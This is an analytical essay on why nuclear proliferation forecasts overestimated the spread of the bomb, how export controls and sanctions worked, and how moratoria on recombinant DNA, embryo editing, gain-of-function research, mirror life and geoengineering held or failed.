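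Kennedy was drawing on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), a review of declassified documents, names the eight countries that McNamara thought might get the bomb by 1973. By then, China had tested one in 1964 and Israel had secretly built one in 1967. India exploded its device in 1974, and South Africa built its six weapons in the 1980s. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

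American intelligence later overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons again. In 1966 it had judged that only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. But in 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test, the CIA listed ten countries that might follow, according to Asterisk. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built weapons. South Africa later disarmed, and there are nine nuclear states today.

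### Ability and intent

The forecasters treated a country's ability to build a bomb as a sign that it would build one. McNamara had the information to avoid this mistake, because his study rated each country's motive as well as its ability. The table compares some of his 1963 ratings with what happened.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
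| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Considered a bomb, then stopped |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built a bomb in 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Sought a bomb, gave up after 1967 |

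Eight of these countries could have tested a bomb within about six years, but only three of them ever built one. The motive ratings were much better predictors. In his full list, McNamara unconditionally rated the motives of eight countries "low" or "very low", and none of them ever built a bomb. He still counted Australia among his eight likely nuclear states, although he rated its motive low and could not say how long it would need.

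The secret estimates of the time were more accurate than the public warnings. In June 1963 the intelligence agencies judged that probably only China had started a weapons programme. They expected India, Japan and a few others to continue civilian work, in some cases far enough to shorten the path to a bomb, which amounts to hedging. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2021) checked close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were right. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but became highly accurate in the 1960s because the analysts had learned from their failures. Later analysts seem to have forgotten the lesson, judging by the CIA's list of ten and a 1982 estimate that treated the further spread of the bomb as inevitable.

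A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Fearing the spread of nuclear weapons, the Kennedy administration secured a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force, which was never created, to reduce Germany's desire for its own. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates American estimates, said the danger had shrunk because governments had never wanted the bomb as much as Washington once thought, and because the disadvantages of getting it had grown over the previous decade while the expected benefits had fallen. So forecasters may have overestimated demand from the start, policy may have reduced it, or both. A list of predictions can't show how much each contributed, so researchers turned to comparing all countries, including those that never tried to build the bomb.

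### Counting countries year by year

Many later studies build on Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), which covers 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. Each observation is a country-year, meaning one country in one year, so Sweden alone supplies 56. Singh and Way distinguished three stages. A state explores when it seriously considers a bomb but takes no major steps. It pursues a bomb when cabinet-level officials decide to build one, or when it moves towards a weapon or develops technology that has no other purpose. It acquires a bomb when it has a working device.

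The study used a hazard model, which medical researchers use to study survival. For each year, the model estimates the chance that a state will take a step it has not yet taken, and how much that chance changes with the state's wealth, enemies, allies and trade. Richer and more industrial states were more likely to proceed, and so were states in dangerous surroundings. States with a great power's protection or close ties to the world economy were less likely to proceed. These results give some support to both the security explanation and Solingen's argument about trade.

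In Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which reuses Singh and Way's measure, a state that passed an industrial threshold of steel and electricity output had about seven times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. This mostly separates countries that could not have built a bomb from countries that could, so it is little help in explaining the choices of capable countries. Lavoy points out that in the estimates of the 1960s the likely new nuclear states were advanced industrial countries, while in the 1985 study the danger came only from developing ones.

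Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) examined separately why states start weapons programmes and why they acquire weapons. It scored technical ability by adding up resources such as uranium deposits, metallurgists, explosives specialists and the capacity to make nitric acid. Technical ability and security fears both made a programme more likely. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, but the treaty did not stop governments that were already building.

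The result on the treaty is hard to interpret. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a researcher would ideally assign membership at random and see which group built more bombs. But governments choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb joined gladly, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. One way round this is to compare members with one another over time. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow did so in a 2022 article on compliance, which covered weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, and found that members were more likely to pursue the bomb after a run of recent violations by others. This fits the idea that states hold back if their neighbours do, although worsening international conditions could also cause both the violations and the new programmes.

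Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) found that states protected by an ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. A simple comparison understates the effect of protection because great powers tend to protect states in danger, which are the most likely to want a bomb. But the United States often made protection conditional on having no bomb, and a comparison that ignores this overstates the effect of the promise by including the effect of the threat to withdraw it. Averaging over all allies also combines firm guarantees, like the one that reassured Japan, with doubtful ones, like the one Pakistan had when it built its bomb.

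### Leaders who had been rebels

Most of these studies don't account for who governs a state. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) uses data on 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and records which of them had taken part in a rebellion against a state. It counts anyone who had tried to overthrow a government, so the list includes Mao Zedong and Park Chung-hee, who came to power through a coup. Former rebels were 542% more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, or a little over six times as likely.

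They argue that a person who has fought for power knows how easily governments fall, values independence highly and distrusts an ally's promises. They also argue that rebels who reach high office tend to tolerate risk and, because they have succeeded before, underestimate what a weapons programme will cost. Charles de Gaulle, whom they count as a rebel, accepted the American alliance but insisted that France control its own defence. Japan's leaders since the 1950s had not been rebels and generally trusted the United States.

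Unstable and threatened countries could produce both rebels and bomb programmes, so Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for civil war, type of government and irregular routes to office. They also used country fixed effects, which compare leaders of the same country and so remove the influence of anything permanent about it, such as geography. The result held under these checks and when they left out de Gaulle, the most debatable case. But the within-country comparison rests almost entirely on the few countries where a leader started a programme.

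A rebel past is easier to test than the oppositional nationalism that Hymans studied, because it is on record before the leader takes office. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that rebellion may be one of the experiences that produce oppositional nationalists.

Former rebels are about six times as likely as other leaders to start a nuclear weapons programme, but the chance is still small. If an ordinary leader has a 0.2% chance of starting one in a given year, a former rebel has about 1.3%. Almost no former rebels seek the bomb.

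### Why fifteen cases are too few

The evidence in Miller's tables is thin. His data for 1954 to 2000 cover 6,198 country-years, and the rates he reports imply that a state started to pursue nuclear weapons in only fifteen of them. Someone who predicted every year that no state would start would have been right 99.8% of the time without learning anything.

Rarity also means that even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms. A model that caught twelve of the fifteen starts and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other country-years would raise about 320 alarms, of which twelve would be real. An official who acted on all of them would spend nearly all their effort on states with no such plans, much as the forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s worried about Sweden and Japan.

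So few countries have started weapons programmes that a single one can change a result. Only Argentina began a programme while it had a power reactor running, and scholars still argue about whether it ever meant to build a bomb. In the simplest version of Miller's analysis, countries with a reactor running or under construction had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme. Without Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, the figure fell to about 2.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Researchers also disagree about which states pursued the bomb. Way's list includes Australia and Egypt in the 1960s, while a 1966 American estimate concluded that neither was seeking one.

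By the 2010s scholars had proposed more than thirty causes of nuclear proliferation, twice the number of weapons programs that had been started. According to Solingen and Malnight's *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023), Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) subjected 31 of these causes to three tests.

Extreme bounds analysis tests whether a finding depends on which other variables researchers include in a model. An analyst refits the model with different combinations of variables and records the highest and lowest effect estimated for each one. If trade seems to discourage countries from building nuclear weapons in some combinations and to encourage them in others, the original finding depended on the choice of model.

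Cross-validation tests how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. The analyst fits the model to part of the data and uses it to predict the rest. A model with many variables can fit fifteen past cases almost perfectly by matching their chance features, but it then predicts the remaining cases poorly because those features do not recur.

A random forest is a large set of decision trees that split the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a rival or an ally. Each tree uses a random part of the data, and the forest averages their predictions. The method can find combinations that an ordinary model misses, for example that a rival matters only to states without an ally.

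No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation in Bell's tests, and the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. Bell concluded that the correlations are too weak to show that enemies, allies or trade affect proliferation, but he did not rule out that they do.

Solingen and Malnight accept most of this and attribute much of it to crude measures. A count of military disputes does not show whether a government felt threatened, and a government's fears depend on who is in it. The volume of trade does not show whether a government's supporters want an open economy. Park's South Korea, for example, turned towards exports in 1964, when it still traded very little. Solingen and Malnight add that the 31 variables did not include the strength of outward-looking coalitions. Solingen has an interest in this point because the theory is her own, but Bell could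 indeed test only what others had measured. Even a better measure would have to be tested on the same fifteen starts.

Another possible reason for the weak results is that the causes changed. A statistical model normally assumes that an enemy or an ally has the same effect in 1950 as in 1995, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in between and the technology became easier to get. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built models from a moving window of years and tested each one on other periods. If the causes were constant, each model should work about equally well in all periods, but he found that they had shifted. A cause that mattered strongly for twenty years and then faded would look weak in an average over the whole period, so this may account for part of Bell's result. However, each window contains even fewer cases, about six starts in an average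 twenty years. Kaplow's result also makes it harder to apply nuclear history to another technology, since the lessons of the 1960s did not fully apply even to the nuclear politics of the 1990s.

### What twenty countries did with centrifuges

The statistics measure a state's ability with stand-ins such as steel output. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former adviser to the US State Department, studied the key technology directly, the gas centrifuge. Making the explosive material is the hardest part of building a bomb, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. One way to make it is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. This isotope sustains a chain reaction and makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas very fast in a narrow cylinder. The heavier isotope drifts towards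 the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry that gas to the next machine. After enough of these steps, the uranium is rich enough for a weapon.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Kemp describes the wartime plant at Oak Ridge that used the first American enrichment method. It employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. McNamara had expected the cost of nuclear weapons to fall by a factor of two to five.

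American officials saw the danger of centrifuges early. In the 1950s Brazil bought centrifuges that would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and the State Department still judged the purchase to be against American interests. In 1960 a senior official warned that countries might use the process secretly, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. The United States began to keep its own research secret, but its officials worried that this would achieve nothing if the West German and Dutch programmes, which were under no such control, published theirs.

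The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a 1960s Union Carbide study of gas centrifuge proliferation. The study estimated that highly industrial countries such as Sweden would need about five years, intermediate ones such as Israel or Brazil about six and a half, and non-industrial ones such as Cuba or Egypt about eight. The non-industrial countries would need help from an industrial country and would find it hard to hide the plant.

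Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the need for help has since disappeared. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, read secret British and American studies from the time, and interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports from his article that fourteen countries got centrifuges with a minimum of people and technical resources, at a level that many or most developing countries could now match. Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, by which time ordinary workshops could do what had required the best engineering of the 1950s.

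Kemp concludes that export controls cannot stop a state from making the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, which is good enough for a bomb, because the state needs no foreign designs or any material that exporters could withhold. A centrifuge plant is also very hard to find because it is small and uses little power, so exporting countries may not learn of it in time to respond. He therefore wants governments to focus on motives instead of technology, by reducing the threats that make states want a bomb and by making its owners less respected.

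He makes an exception for governments that do not know how to organise research. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this. Denying such governments technology can make that weakness worse.

Kemp's history is also some of the best evidence that countries forgo nuclear weapons because they don't want them. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Kemp thinks they were content with having the capability and valued their ties with the United States and its allies more than a bomb they did not urgently need. If he is right about the date, the technical barrier fell for nearly every state some forty years ago, and no wave of new nuclear states followed. But inspections and the threat of sanctions grew stronger in the same decades, so lack of desire is not the only explanation.

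Most countries that wanted a bomb took foreign help. Wood, Glaser and Kemp trace the centrifuge's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iraq relied on a German firm, H+H, whose owners knew little about centrifuges and wanted more Iraqi business, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. One of the owners first met the head of Iraq's programme in early 1988.

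A defender of export controls would say that these governments bought from smugglers because they could not easily make the machines themselves. Kemp could answer that buying is quicker, and that the trade took place despite the controls. Both could be right, and the cases can't settle the question, because the countries that succeeded alone mostly did not want weapons and so had no reason to hurry or hide. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (LobeLog), the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins agrees with Kemp that policy should shift towards motives, but he doubts that one article will end a dispute that has divided American specialists since 1945.

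### Evidence that controls and sanctions worked

After India's 1974 test, the exporting countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would sell only under international inspection, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set further guidelines. In the same decade, the United States tried to stop Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan from buying plants that could produce bomb material. Every buyer said the plant was for civilian energy. According to Miller, the United States wholly or partly succeeded each time, by preventing the sale or tightening the inspections. Of the five, only Pakistan later built a bomb, though it did so using centrifuges.

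Several studies have found that nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely, which suggests that withholding aid should make them less likely. In a 2014 article, Robert Brown and Kaplow found this even for International Atomic Energy Agency aid, when it was for making and reprocessing fuel. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for such aid, so the aid may be a result of that wish and not a cause of the programme.

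Miller's own evidence concerns civilian nuclear energy programmes, which many experts expected to spread the bomb because they train engineers and produce plutonium. Twenty-eight countries with such a programme never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009. In nine statistical models, Miller found no reliable link between having an energy programme and starting a weapons programme, and in seven of them the estimated effect was slightly negative. He admits that a real effect would be hard to detect because weapons programmes rarely start. Among states that pursued the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme got it, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

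Miller attributes the lack of a link to two political effects that offset the technical help. One is that energy programmes attract attention. He used 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of cases where the country had power reactors running or under construction, and in 51.5% of cases where it did not. However, they overestimated it in 48.1% of cases with reactors and 15.2% without, so they were right about equally often, a little over a third of the time. Reactors made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. Suspicion can be enough to bring pressure, and states that sought a bomb alongside an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29% of years, against 8.9% for those that sought one without an energy programme.

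The other effect is that a country with reactors has more to lose. Most reactors run on enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had reactors in operation, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type. With so few suppliers, reactor fuel is more like AI chips than like basic centrifuges, which a state can make in workshops.

Sweden shows how this can restrain a government. In the late 1940s it designed its energy programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s its reactors depended on heavy water from the United States, and using them for a bomb would have broken the spirit of the supply agreement. Swedish officials then found that reactors fuelled with American enriched uranium would be cheaper. Washington deliberately kept the price of that fuel low, and the fuel came with inspections. Miller does not claim that this alone ended Swedish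 interest in the bomb, and Debs and Monteiro give the main credit to expected American protection.

In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from the United States, and from Canada, which refused to supply reactors unless Seoul gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. Both countries also faced the threat of losing military protection, so it is hard to say how much the fuel threat achieved by itself. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, since all the governments concerned were friendly to Washington.

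In the terms of the earlier rule, US exports to these countries lowered C, the cost of building a bomb, but raised P, the penalty for trying, by more. A government that has never bought anything has no supplies to lose, which is why Miller's findings and Kemp's are easier to reconcile than they look. Miller cites Kemp and agrees that a state which wants to avoid notice should skip the reactors and enrich uranium in secret. Iraq did this after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Two years after the bombing, the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme there and thought that Iraq would depend on a foreign reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

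Sanctions look ineffective once imposed, because they mostly fall on states that have already decided to accept them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions mainly works by deterring states that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the successes are programmes that were never started. The threat also has to be credible. France built its bomb before Washington had a firm policy. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they disarmed. The United States punished India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the penalties when it needed their governments for other purposes.

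Delaying a nuclear programme may matter more than it appears from the final tally, because whether a country wants a bomb depends partly on who is in power. If former rebels are six times as likely to want one, a ten-year delay may outlast the rule of the leader who ordered the programme. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, but both refused. Egypt gave up the attempt after losing the 1967 war and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In North Korea, the same family stayed in power and there was little foreign trade to lose. The country tested its first weapon in 2006, about 26 years after it began building its plutonium reactor.

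## Moratoria in biology and other technologies left unused

Nuclear history offers only about fifteen starts to learn from, and heads of government made nearly all the decisions. In biology, the people who could have gone ahead were mostly scientists. Their usual tool is the moratorium, a temporary halt, agreed or imposed, to a line of research or use. Four biological moratoria since 1974 differ mainly in who controlled the money and whether anyone could yet do what they forbade.

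### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism, splice it into a ring of bacterial DNA and have bacteria copy it. Few laboratories had the skill, but Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen's method was simple enough to spread quickly. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment after colleagues objected. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut.

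In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not naturally have, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but the field was small and other laboratories depended on the signatories for materials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, also paid for much of the work and could refuse further grants. No serious breach came to light.

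The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the pause with a graded system. Potentially more dangerous experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH turned this system into guidelines, which also prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for the most potent toxins.

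The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, took none, and in 1978 its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. They had built their gene chemically, so it escaped the strictest rules, while a rival Harvard team working with natural human DNA had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England. The NIH soon loosened the guidelines because there had been no accidents and tests suggested that the laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the gut. The pause gave Berg's group the time to think that it had asked for. The episode is good evidence that scientists can stop for some months when they expect to start again, but not that they would give something up for good.

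### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this possible for many molecular biologists with access to a fertility clinic. In 2015 a summit of scientists declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had kept his project largely secret, announced that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later.

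In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in Nature for a global moratorium on the birth of gene-edited children. They wanted governments to ban such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then allow them only with public notice and debate. Laboratory research could continue. Other leading scientists, including Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, preferred strict regulation, and governments never agreed on a moratorium.

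Enforcement came mostly through national law. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The US Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. No other team is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo since.

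In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year international halt to heritable gene editing. They had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, because their members develop treatments whose effects patients don't pass on to their children, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business. Investors have since begun to fund embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 to study it. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing its gene-repair technology in cells. Its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The moratorium proposed in 2019 would have allowed this work. But each good safety result would weaken one of the main arguments for a moratorium,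 and opponents would have to rely more on ethical arguments.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters germs so that they cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In 2011, with NIH funding, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Few laboratories had the secure rooms and expertise to repeat this. In January 2012 the leading flu researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day pause, which they extended to about a year.

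Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories revived the argument in 2014. A group co-founded by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt until the risks had been properly assessed. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The halt also affected research abroad that the United States funded. In December 2017 the NIH replaced it with case-by-case review, and by early 2019 officials had approved both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work again.

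The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports, and they remain suspended.

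The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turned the suspension into a standing funding ban. It replaced a 2024 oversight policy, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the health department's preparedness office. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names most of the seven kinds of result the ban covers, including greater harm, resistance to treatment, wider host range and the revival of extinct pathogens. Earlier rules concentrated on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the new policy appears to apply to all pathogens. A researcher who breaks it can lose federal money and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years. Agencies were due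 to put it into effect in mid-November 2026.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters in an article republished by Huxiu that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology would rather see money spent on safer facilities and better training. The tuberculosis projects are these critics' best example, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

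The ban works through control of funding, so, as under the 1976 guidelines, a privately funded laboratory can still do the work. The policy commits officials only to exploring ways to manage that risk, and restricting private research would require a new law.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to attack it. If it could also live on nutrients that have no handedness, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

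In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, and researchers in several countries took it up, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The 38 asked scientists not to try to create such bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence of safety emerged. Some of them, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

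Mirror organisms were still strictly hypothetical in July, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), and remained so in November, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect them. Until this summer, the halt on research depended only on agreement among scientists. The new US policy denies the research federal funding, but Huxiu notes that no government had passed a law against it and that scientists disagree about a ban at this stage.

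No one has yet been able to build mirror life, so scientists have not declined to build it in the way that some countries able to build nuclear weapons have declined to. They promised in advance not to build it, when they had little to give up. Deciding which research to rule out is harder. Ireland explains that mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, and chemists who make ever larger ones for that purpose also produce some of the parts of a mirror cell. A detection method would help, because someone could then notice a breach without relying on the person responsible to announce it, as He Jiankui did.

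### Cooling the planet, nuclear power and deliberate infection

AI Impacts has collected examples of technologies that people did not pursue despite incentives, and these extend beyond biology laboratories. It says its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study in detail. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished studies and eleven further candidates, including genetically modified crops, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

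| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners block the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Politics, local opposition and famous accidents |
| Covid-19 vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in all | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but not for delay |

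Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the global benefit. Until 2006 the subject was close to taboo, and scientists published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued for research, and by 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Two teams tried to test stratospheric particles outdoors between 2010 and 2023, but neither succeeded. Campaigners opposed the tests, most climate scientists disliked the idea, and governments gave it little money. Officials say they can't use geoengineering until someone shows that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that might show this.

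Campaigners are the most visible opponents, but Low, Baum and Sovacool (2023) studied opposition to 21 climate-intervention experiments and found that scientists often disputed them too. The taboo is now weakening. According to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, researchers have begun small outdoor experiments, though those the public can see still meet strong opposition. Stardust, a company that wants to sell solar geoengineering to governments, raised $60 million in 2025.

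Countries made very different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and the country closed its last plant by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a government's attempt to bring it back. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. A study cited by AI Impacts found that closing half of the German plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 deaths from air pollution, and saved $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk.

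The United States never banned nuclear power, but stricter safety rules made new plants very expensive. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those of the 1960s. To estimate the loss, AI Impacts starts from an American cost of about $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction makes up 80%, or $120. At South Korean prices, construction would cost a quarter as much, or $30, bringing the total to $60, roughly $20 less than coal. Across a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, that would save $16 billion a year, which is above the range that AI Impacts gives for the whole category in its list. The same calculation gives almost no saving compared with natural gas, which replaced much of America's coal between 2010 and 2022, so most of the financial incentive to build reactors disappeared without anyone having to resist it.

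The estimate for vaccine trials is the weakest of the three. In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then infect them on purpose, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a calculation that such trials would have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The upper figure is eight times the lower, so the calculation apparently uses the same number of life-years for every month. If each death means the loss of about ten years of life, having vaccines a month earlier would have saved roughly 72,000 lives.

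Yet a faster trial might not have made the vaccines available any sooner. In October 2020 the American drug regulator required two months of safety data on half of the participants, and Witold Więcek, in *pandemic clinical trials*, points out that this requirement, not the wait for proof that the vaccines worked, determined when they were approved. Running a separate safety trial alongside a challenge trial might still have saved some time, but only if the regulator had also changed its rules. Challenge trials are also not forbidden, and researchers ran at least sixty between 1970 and 2018.

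Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons, some of which he describes as speculative, from the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Strong social norms work best when regulations back them. A prestigious scientist can do a lot to uphold or break a norm while a field is young, as Crutzen did. Limiting the use of a technology also slows its development, because producers learn by making things. If each doubling of total output cuts the price by 20%, a halt that prevents three doublings leaves the price nearly twice what it would have been (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95). Opponents can then fairly object to the high price, which their own campaign helped cause.

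### Which conditions helped

Six conditions might explain why a halt holds. The ratings are rough judgements, and they describe the period when the halt was strongest.

| Case | Few specialists | Funders in control | Revulsion | Weak commercial pull | Cheap substitute | Easy to see a breach | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | Some | At first | No | No | Seven months, then rules |
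| Embryo editing | No | Partly | Strong | Yes, now changing | Usually | Only at birth | One known breach, companies preparing |
| Gain-of-function | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly | No | Three years, and again since 2025 |
| Mirror life | Yes | Partly | Some | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Nobody able to build it |
| Geoengineering | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes, now changing | No | Yes, at scale | No large-scale use |
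| Nuclear power in Italy | No | No, voters decided | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | No plants since 1990 |
| Challenge trials | No | No, ethics boards decided | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rare |

A voluntary pause is possible when a field has few specialists, because everyone who could break it knows everyone else. It becomes harder to maintain as more people learn the skill. By 2018, CRISPR was common enough that a single determined scientist could ignore a consensus that nearly all his colleagues accepted.

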